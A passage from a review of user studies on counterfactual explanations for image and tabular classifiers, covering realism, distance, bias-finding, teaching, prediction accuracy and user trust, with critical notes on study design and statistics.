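The average drawing is never further from the query than the students' drawings are on average. Averaging therefore can't explain the finding that people make large edits, and the typical student may have changed the digit even more. But it could partly explain the finding that people draw typical digits. If one student draws a loop too high and another draws it too low, the average puts it in the middle, so the averaged digit may look more typical than any of the originals. Scoring each drawing separately would show how much of this result is due to averaging.

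The task may also have encouraged large edits. As Delaney and colleagues describe the program, students could draw, erase or start again, but could not run the network on the new image. An algorithm can find the decision boundary by checking the network's prediction after each step. Without that check, a student could only be sure of crossing the boundary by going well past it. Even a student who thought the smallest change made the best explanation would therefore have had reason to draw a clear "5".

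Most importantly, making an explanation is different from learning from one. The students knew what a "5" looks like, so they could draw a better one without knowing anything about the network. Their drawings are good evidence of what people regard as a proper correction of a digit, but they don't show that someone who saw them would understand why the network had answered "3".

### What people mean by "plausible"

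Both studies use psychological research on plausibility but stress different parts of it. Kuhl and colleagues list several meanings that psychologists and philosophers have given the word. An imagined event may be plausible because it is easy to imagine, differs little from what happened, is likely, or fits what a person already knows.

The technical sense of plausibility, closeness to the real data, corresponds most closely to likelihood, but it matches what a person finds likely only if their experience resembles the training data. Anyone who can read has seen thousands of digits, so a high-density "8" is also easy to imagine and fits what they know. Nobody has fed these aliens before, so every meal seems equally likely at the start of the game. The only sense of plausibility left is then similarity to the player's last choice, which favours the closest counterfactual.

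If this is right, technically plausible counterfactuals should seem more plausible to people who know the subject. Förster, Hühn and colleagues, in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, tested this using a neural network that sorted nearly 45,000 German houses into eight price ranges from tabular data. Their method searches for a counterfactual that is close to the query and lies where the estimated density of real houses is high. They compared it with a version of Wachter and colleagues' closest-counterfactual search, adapted to handle categories such as the type of heating.

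In one example, the network puts a house built in 1958 in the €200,000 to €350,000 price range. The density-guided counterfactual is slightly larger, has underfloor heating and two more parking spaces, and is well kept instead of in need of renovation. These changes move it to the €600,000 to €800,000 range.

Forty-six students judged houses in the area where they studied, so that they would have some idea of the local market. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated how real and how typical each house seemed, without knowing where its description came from. Some descriptions were of real houses, and others combined values drawn separately at random.

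| Description of the house | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided counterfactual | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Closest counterfactual | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real house | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Random combination of values | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The students rated the density-guided houses as significantly more real and more typical than the closest counterfactuals, and about as real as actual houses. So the two kinds of plausibility are related here, but only weakly. In the median pair, the density-guided house had about 550 times the estimated density of the closest counterfactual, but its realism rating was only 0.28 points higher.

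The students also compared each counterfactual with the original house. They tended to find that the density-guided ones explained the price difference better but were more likely to differ from the original in too many ways (a median of six features changed, compared with three for the others). Neither difference was significant at the usual level. A later article, *User-centric explainable AI* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2022), reports that people also rated its counterfactuals as more feasible than those of existing methods.

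Liedeker, Ell and colleagues ran a broader test in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026). They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals from three tabular datasets, on edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and averaged the ratings for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction into one score. Across all 85, this score hardly correlated with distance from the query or distance from the training data; neither correlation exceeded 0.1 in size. Of the metrics tested, the trust score correlated most strongly with the users' ratings, at 0.31.

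The results also differed across datasets. For mushrooms, both distances had moderate to strong negative correlations with some of the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, people seemed to prefer more comprehensive explanations, and for heart disease no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, though, because the best answer on the printed scale has the lowest number, and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the scale before computing the correlations.

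Predictions of the ratings that combined seven measures were mostly worse than guessing the average rating every time. But the study could detect only strong relationships within a dataset, because each dataset contributed just 25 to 30 counterfactuals. All of them came from the prototype search, which already favours realistic results, so the study may have included too few unrealistic counterfactuals to show how much people dislike them.

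### How people judge advice about loans

Studies of credit decisions instead test whether people would accept the explanation or follow its advice. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. The participants submitted their details for an imaginary application and waited two weeks for the answer. All were refused, and each received five counterfactuals, each showing a successful applicant's profile. The profiles belonged to real people, so every counterfactual was realistic and only its distance from the participant's own profile varied.

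How far a counterfactual was from the original case had no effect on whether people found the explanation reasonable. Some of the closest counterfactuals met with disbelief. One participant, told that a university degree instead of a junior college one would have been enough, replied "That's it?" Another, whose counterfactual had ten differences, including a promotion from employee to company president, gave it the top mark. People were most willing to act on the advice when the change was smallest, but beyond a certain distance, larger changes didn't make them any less willing.

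The doubters had reason to doubt, because every refused applicant was turned down for requesting a loan too large for their income, and Tominaga and colleagues had deliberately left income out of the profiles. A degree would not have changed the decision. Their result may therefore apply less to small changes in general than to small changes that seem too trivial to be the real reason.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, examined which distance people have in mind. In a pilot study, 20 people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and repeatedly chose between two counterfactuals. They picked the one with the smaller ordinary distance only 64 per cent of the time. Their comments showed that they disagreed about which changes were hard. One person, for example, considered changing jobs easier than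 borrowing less.

In the main study, 41 people first made 25 such choices. From these, Choudhury and colleagues estimated a personal weight $w_i$ for each feature, and used it in the distance

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\mathrm{range}_i}.$$

Suppose one counterfactual raises a person's income by a tenth of its range, and another lowers the loan amount by a fifth of its range. The first is closer by unweighted distance. But if income has a weight of 3 for this person and the loan amount a weight of 1, the weighted distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second is closer.

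In a second session, people chose the counterfactual that was closer, by their own weights, 80 per cent of the time. They also rejected changes beyond certain limits, such as a pay rise of more than 20 per cent. Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits in a model that they say predicts people's preferences with 84 per cent accuracy. That figure is 27 correct predictions out of 32, on data from the same study the model was based on.

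Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, also found that weights learned from pairwise choices worked best, but only after they added choices made by language models in place of people.

These results support closeness as a criterion for advice, provided that the distance reflects what each person finds difficult. They provide little evidence about realism, because Choudhury and colleagues generated each feature of their imaginary applicants independently, so the data contained no natural combinations of features for a counterfactual to violate.

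A preference for an explanation also doesn't show that it works. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked people to plan courses for students whose internship applications had failed. Some saw a counterfactual, and others saw only a list of the features that had counted most. The two groups' plans led to acceptance about equally often. People liked the list format least, but those who saw it found quicker plans when the timetable made the counterfactual's suggestion slow to carry out.

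### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. In the alien game, people had to improve their own choices by trial and error, and a small correction is easy to apply to the next choice. Delaney and colleagues' students had to repair an image, which is easiest if they make it a clear example of the right class. Participants in the house study judged what looked real, and those in the loan studies said what they would accept or do. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, by Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, likewise argues that people need different counterfactuals depending on whether they want to make a decision, understand a model or test its robustness.

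Prior knowledge probably explains part of the rest. An odd house or digit may distract people or make them distrust the explanation, because they can tell it is odd. They can't tell whether a meal for aliens is odd, so they gain nothing from a realistic one. No study has yet varied prior knowledge while keeping the task the same, so this is still a conjecture.

The number of features matters too. In a table with a few named features, the closest counterfactual is usually readable, and the alien game gives some reason to prefer it for beginners. In an image, it is often invisible, so it would be a mistake to cite Kuhl and colleagues in favour of minimal edits there. It would be just as wrong to cite Delaney and colleagues as showing that people learn more from typical images. (They themselves cite the alien game as having found no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual.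 That fits the players' ratings but leaves out their performance.)

For images, the more useful comparison is between two realistic counterfactuals, one that stops just after the network's answer changes and one that continues to a typical member of the new class. The first shows more precisely where the decision boundary lies. The second makes it easier to see what has changed, but includes changes that weren't needed to change the answer. Nobody has compared how much people learn from each.

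### An experiment that could decide

The studies so far have mostly changed distance and realism together, or changed only one of them. An experiment could vary them separately with four groups of people who all see the same queries and the same network. Two groups would see realistic counterfactuals, one just across the decision boundary and the other well beyond it. The other two would see unrealistic counterfactuals at matching distances, for example with scattered pixels in place of a stroke. Every change would have to be visible, and the network should give the matched images similar probabilities so that one group does not get clearer examples of the new class.

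Half of each group would study digits, and the other half would study invented symbols whose strokes combine according to fixed rules. Unlike the alien meals, the symbols would have a data manifold, but nobody would know it in advance. If realism helped only with digits, it would probably work through prior knowledge. If it also helped with the symbols, people would be learning the structure of the data from the explanations. If people learned more from the nearer counterfactuals in both cases, the result of the alien game would apply well beyond the game.

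Afterwards, everyone would predict the network's answers to new images without seeing any explanations. Many of these images would have to be ones the network gets wrong, because otherwise anyone who can read digits would score about 99 per cent on an accurate network without having learned anything about it. Each prediction should count separately, so that early luck does not compound as it did with the aliens. The experiment would also have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups takes about 175 people in each, and Kuhl and colleagues had 74 in total.

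## Do counterfactuals help people understand a classifier?

Few researchers who propose a counterfactual method test it on people. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 117 papers, 100 of which proposed a method, and found user studies in 36. Designers had tested 25 of the methods on users, and had compared only 7 of those with another method. Later papers sometimes give 7 per cent as the share with any user study. The counts stop in 2021, when the share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

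Keane and colleagues also say that many of the existing studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics. Delaney and colleagues give an extreme example, in which Akula and others compared ten kinds of explanation using 20 experts. Two experts therefore assessed each kind, judging five images each.

Researchers have also used "understanding" to mean different things. Some test whether people can find a classifier's biases or predict its answers. Others ask how satisfied people are with an explanation, or how much they trust the classifier. A gain on one of these measures is weak evidence of a gain on the others. Results also depend heavily on the comparison group, because beating a confusing explanation is easier than beating no explanation.

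### Finding a classifier's biases

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful test with images. It tested whether explanations help people find biases better than simply looking at images and the classifier's predictions. To know the right answers in advance, the researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved towards the middle of the body in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. The two animals are equally likely over a narrow range of leg positions, so the network could classify them better by using other cues.

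Colour was one such cue, since Stretchies in the ambiguous range were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks, from cubes to spheres, also correlated with the class, but only where the legs already identified it. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

A network may ignore a bias in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues tested what their network had learned by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the background flipped the network's answer almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks. But changing the background raised or lowered the score at random, while changing the shape or colour tended to move it in a consistent direction. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape mattered and background and posture did not.

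The classifier was an invertible network, in effect a normalizing flow whose features $z = \varphi(x)$ feed a linear layer with the score $s = w \cdot z + b$. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues moved the features along the weights and ran the network backwards:

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad s(x') = s(x) + \alpha\,\|w\|^2 .$$

The classifier itself draws the image, so the objection that a separate generator may add its own ideas does not apply.

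Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees, divided them into three equal groups and trained them with videos. The counterfactual group saw rows of images in which one animal gradually changed from a Peeky into a Stretchy. The comparison group saw 50 ordinary images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. The concept group saw patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's features, with example images that highlighted the relevant region.

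Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system, so guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed they had misunderstood the task, which left 192 participants. The last three columns give the share of correct judgements in each group.

| Attribute | Answers flipped by changing it | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
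|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | – | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted images (p = 0.44). They helped people recognise that the legs and the colour were important, but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant. All three differences were significant, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned the tests of individual attributes. The concept group did worse than guessing. They had trouble interpreting the highlighted regions, which often covered the whole animal and so did not show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

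The participants' written reasons help explain the result for colour. Many people assumed a relevant attribute had to fit every image. One person who saw the sorted images ruled out colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they had seen. Others thought in terms of likelihood, like the participant in the counterfactual group who wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue". Counterfactuals probably make the colour bias easier to find because the same animal becomes redder as it turns into a Stretchy, so people don't have to compare different animals and allow for exceptions.

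Slight changes in the background similarly misled some people. In the counterfactual group, 29 people wrote that they saw no change in the background. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Those 12 make up nearly all of the about 13 people in the group who got the background wrong. Sixt and colleagues measured the images with a second network and found that the background had changed by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for the legs.

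The counterfactuals were faithful, since the classifier responded slightly to the background. But people saw only that something had changed, and had to guess whether the change was large enough to matter. A simulated user, like the program Bender and colleagues used to evaluate counterfactuals, might not misjudge the change as people did.

Sorted images are a hard baseline for counterfactuals to beat, and they are easy to produce because they need only the classifier's outputs. But in a preliminary study, only 49 per cent of the 43 people who used them recognised that colour mattered. An auditor could reasonably start with sorted images, then use counterfactuals to check for weak biases that have many exceptions.

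The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the questionnaire listed the five attributes, including the animal's colour. An auditor would have to think of the copyright tag or the hospital's tint without such a list.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Other experiments use the classifier to teach people. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used a network that recognised 200 species of bird with 79.4 per cent accuracy. Their method divides the network's features for two photographs, one of the query bird and one of another species, into grids of 7 by 7 cells. It copies a cell from the second grid over a cell in the first, choosing the pair that most raises the network's score for the second species. It repeats this until the network's answer changes, which took 5.3 copies on average for species with similar features.

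The researchers asked 26 graduate students in machine learning to learn pairs of species. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs and then identified five more without help. Students who chose the wrong species during practice received feedback, in one of three forms:

| Feedback after a mistake | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| Regions to exchange between the two birds (counterfactual) | 78.8% |
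| Region most important for the network's answer | 74.3% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1% |

The counterfactual group did best, but the evidence is weak. Goyal and colleagues report that its lead over the group without explanations was significant only at the 87 per cent confidence level, and its lead over the group with one highlighted region only at 51 per cent, both below the usual standard of 95 per cent. In a smaller study, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4 per cent with counterfactuals and 61.7 per cent without explanations. Delaney and colleagues estimate that a reliable version of the main study would need more than 100 participants.

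Later work has sometimes treated the result as more certain than Goyal and colleagues' statistics justify. For example, *SCOUT* (2020), which repeats the task with two harder species, describes this form of teaching as "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right.

Goyal and colleagues' method also often exchanged mismatched body parts. In one of the less successful examples, it replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The highlighted regions showed the same part in both birds only 20 per cent of the time. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) restricts the exchange to matching parts and reports that these counterfactuals helped people learn to distinguish birds better. Because the study compared counterfactual methods with each other, it supports matching the parts more than it supports counterfactuals in general.

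None of these tests measured what people knew about the network. A student who learns that one species has a yellow spot on its wing has learned about birds, and will correctly predict the network's answers only when the network is right. If the network had relied on the water behind a seabird, a faithful counterfactual would have taught the student about the network while making them worse at recognising birds.

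### Predicting the classifier's answers

A more direct test is to ask people what the classifier will answer. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes and colleagues did this with a network that looked for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. To make the counterfactuals, they trained a generator $G$ that turns healthy-looking X-rays into ones with pneumonia, and a generator $F$ that does the reverse. Translating an image there and back has to return roughly the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. They also added a term for the classifier's answer:

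$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\| C(G(x)) - (0, 1) \|_2^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_y\,\| C(F(y)) - (1, 0) \|_2^2 .$$

Here $C$ gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia", $x$ is a healthy-looking X-ray, and $y$ is one with pneumonia. With this term, 94.7 per cent of the counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8 per cent without it.

The study had 118 participants, almost none with health care experience. One group saw counterfactuals, and two others saw regions highlighted by LRP or LIME, standard methods for marking the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output. Everyone predicted the classifier's answer for the same 12 X-rays. The classifier was wrong on half of them, so someone who diagnosed pneumonia perfectly and assumed the classifier was right would have scored only 50 per cent.

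People with counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers about one and a half standard deviations better than either of the other groups. But they could see the explanation while making each prediction, and this may have revealed the answer. The counterfactual should show a clearer lung if the classifier had answered "pneumonia", and a cloudier one if it had answered "healthy". Anyone who noticed the direction of the change could therefore work out the answer, which a highlighted region does not reveal so easily.

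Participants' written answers afterwards are better evidence. Mertes and colleagues asked them what the classifier relied on, and gave points for mentioning how cloudy or clear the lungs were. The counterfactual group scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People in the other groups often mentioned organs or regions instead, including the abdomen and the armpits. Counterfactuals evidently conveyed the main cue better than highlighting did, though the study had no group without explanations.

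Studies with tabular data more often include such a group, and usually remove the explanations before the test. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would classify someone as over the drink-driving limit. The app used a standard formula based on the person's weight, gender, alcohol intake and drinking time, and on whether they had eaten.

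Participants first predicted 40 cases, and after each one they saw the app's answer with a sentence that depended on their group. For example, the counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Participants then predicted 40 new cases without feedback. The table gives the accuracy over both phases, and average satisfaction and trust on scales from 8 to 40.

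| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but only by 4.6 percentage points. It did not do significantly better than the causal group, so the benefit may come partly from naming an important feature. The cases were also unusually simple to explain, because changing a single feature was always enough to reverse the app's judgement.

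In all three groups, people improved between the two phases on questions about gender and whether somebody had eaten, but not on those about weight, alcohol or time. When a feature has only two values, one counterfactual shows the only alternative, but for weight it shows just one other value that would have changed the answer, so people still have to work out where the threshold lies for the next person.

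Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found that neither of two kinds of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of a system's advice. Their 45 participants imagined having type 1 diabetes, and a simulated system advised them on their insulin dose. One group received contrasts with explicit thresholds, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group received two similar past situations, one with the same advice and one with different advice. The control group received no explanations. After 18 practice situations, all participants predicted the advice for 30 new ones.

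The contrasts did help people name the factor that decided the advice. Even the control group did this correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, perhaps because the system's rules were intuitive. Several participants who received explanations said they found them hard to apply to new situations. With only 15 people in each group, the study could also have missed a benefit as small as the one Warren and colleagues found.

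Counterfactuals may also demand more effort than other explanations. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to say whether a changed input would alter a system's recommendation. They took longer and made more mistakes than when they only had to predict the recommendation.

### Explaining groups and intervals

Two later studies tried to make counterfactuals easier to generalise from. The first, *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren and others, 2023), used a classifier that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary counterfactuals give each person different target values, such as 45 hours of work and a doctorate for one person. Group counterfactuals give five similar people the same values, such as 50 hours of work and a bachelor's degree.

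The 207 participants saw explanations while practising on 40 people, then predicted the classifier's answers for 40 others without explanations. Those who had seen individual counterfactuals were right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for those who had seen group counterfactuals and 83.2 per cent for those who had also seen a hint that the cases belonged together. The differences between the three conditions were not significant on a standard test. The researchers emphasise a significant upward trend across the conditions, but average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it.

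Participants were already about 80 per cent accurate during practice, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy rose between practice and test in all three conditions, but this may have come from practice alone. As in Gajcin and colleagues' study of semifactuals, every participant received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether counterfactuals helped at all.

The other study, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), compared ordinary counterfactuals with intervals, which give a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of a single value. For example, a user might learn that a model would have valued a house above some figure if it had anywhere from 115 to 140 square metres, instead of learning this only for 120. The range gives more information about where the decision boundary lies, and so addresses the difficulty people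 had with weight and alcohol in the drink-driving study.

Röber and colleagues divided 236 people into groups that saw intervals, ordinary counterfactuals, feature importance scores, or no explanation. Participants first estimated the true prices of houses while viewing the model's prediction and any explanation. Those who saw intervals made significantly smaller errors than those without explanations. Ordinary counterfactuals also seemed to reduce errors, but not significantly (p = 0.079).

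Röber and colleagues treat these smaller errors as a sign of understanding. But participants could see the model's prediction, so anyone who copied an accurate prediction would have done well without understanding the model. In the next part, participants saw only the details of a house and had to estimate what the model would predict. This tests understanding more directly, and the groups did not differ significantly.

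The abstract claims that intervals were clearly superior to the other explanations, but the comparisons support a weaker claim. Intervals differed significantly from no explanation but not from ordinary counterfactuals. If one kind of explanation has a significant effect and another falls just short of significance, that does not show that the first is better.

### Satisfaction and trust

People often like counterfactuals, but how much depends on what they are compared with. In the drink-driving study, the counterfactual group was more satisfied and more trusting than the causal group, but not significantly more than the control group, which received no reasons. Participants seem to have disliked the causal sentences, perhaps because the sentences repeated a value they could already see. Mertes and colleagues found that the counterfactual group was more satisfied than either group shown highlighting.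 It also trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did.

Counterfactual examples can also make a classifier look worse. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a network tries to recognise it. Some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Others saw comparative examples, which were similar drawings of different objects, such as pears and potatoes for someone who had drawn an avocado.

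When the network had failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw drawings of the intended object felt they understood the network better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not reliably have these effects. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. Delaney and colleagues add that users could see examples from three different classes at once, which may have confused them.

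This is weak evidence against counterfactuals in general. The comparative examples were existing drawings, so they were more like nearest unlike neighbours than edited versions of the user's own drawing. The study also measured only what people felt, and someone who realises that a network cannot tell an avocado from a pear may rate it as less capable because she understands it better.

People's sense that they understand a system is a poor guide to whether they do. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, people who had received contrasts with thresholds thought they understood the system better than the control group did, but they predicted its advice no better. Across all participants, the correlation between perceived understanding and prediction accuracy was −0.007. Mertes and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the LIME group, which trusted the classifier nearly as much as the counterfactual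 group did but predicted its answers far less accurately. More encouragingly, their counterfactual group was more confident than the other groups when its predictions were correct but not when they were wrong.

Other studies measured trust by what people did. In the last part of the house-price study, participants chose whether to use their own estimate or the model's. Those who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations, but those who had seen ordinary counterfactuals did not. Participants tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates, so relying more on the model was probably sensible here. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, most people relied on the model whatever explanation they had seen, and the difference disappeared.

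Van der Waa and colleagues ran a second experiment, with another 45 people, to see what happens when a system is often wrong. The insulin system gave incorrect advice in a third of the practice situations, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. In the test that followed, people who had seen either contrasts or past examples followed the advice more often than the control group did, even when it was wrong. They also made slightly more correct decisions, though not significantly more, so they had probably accepted more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.
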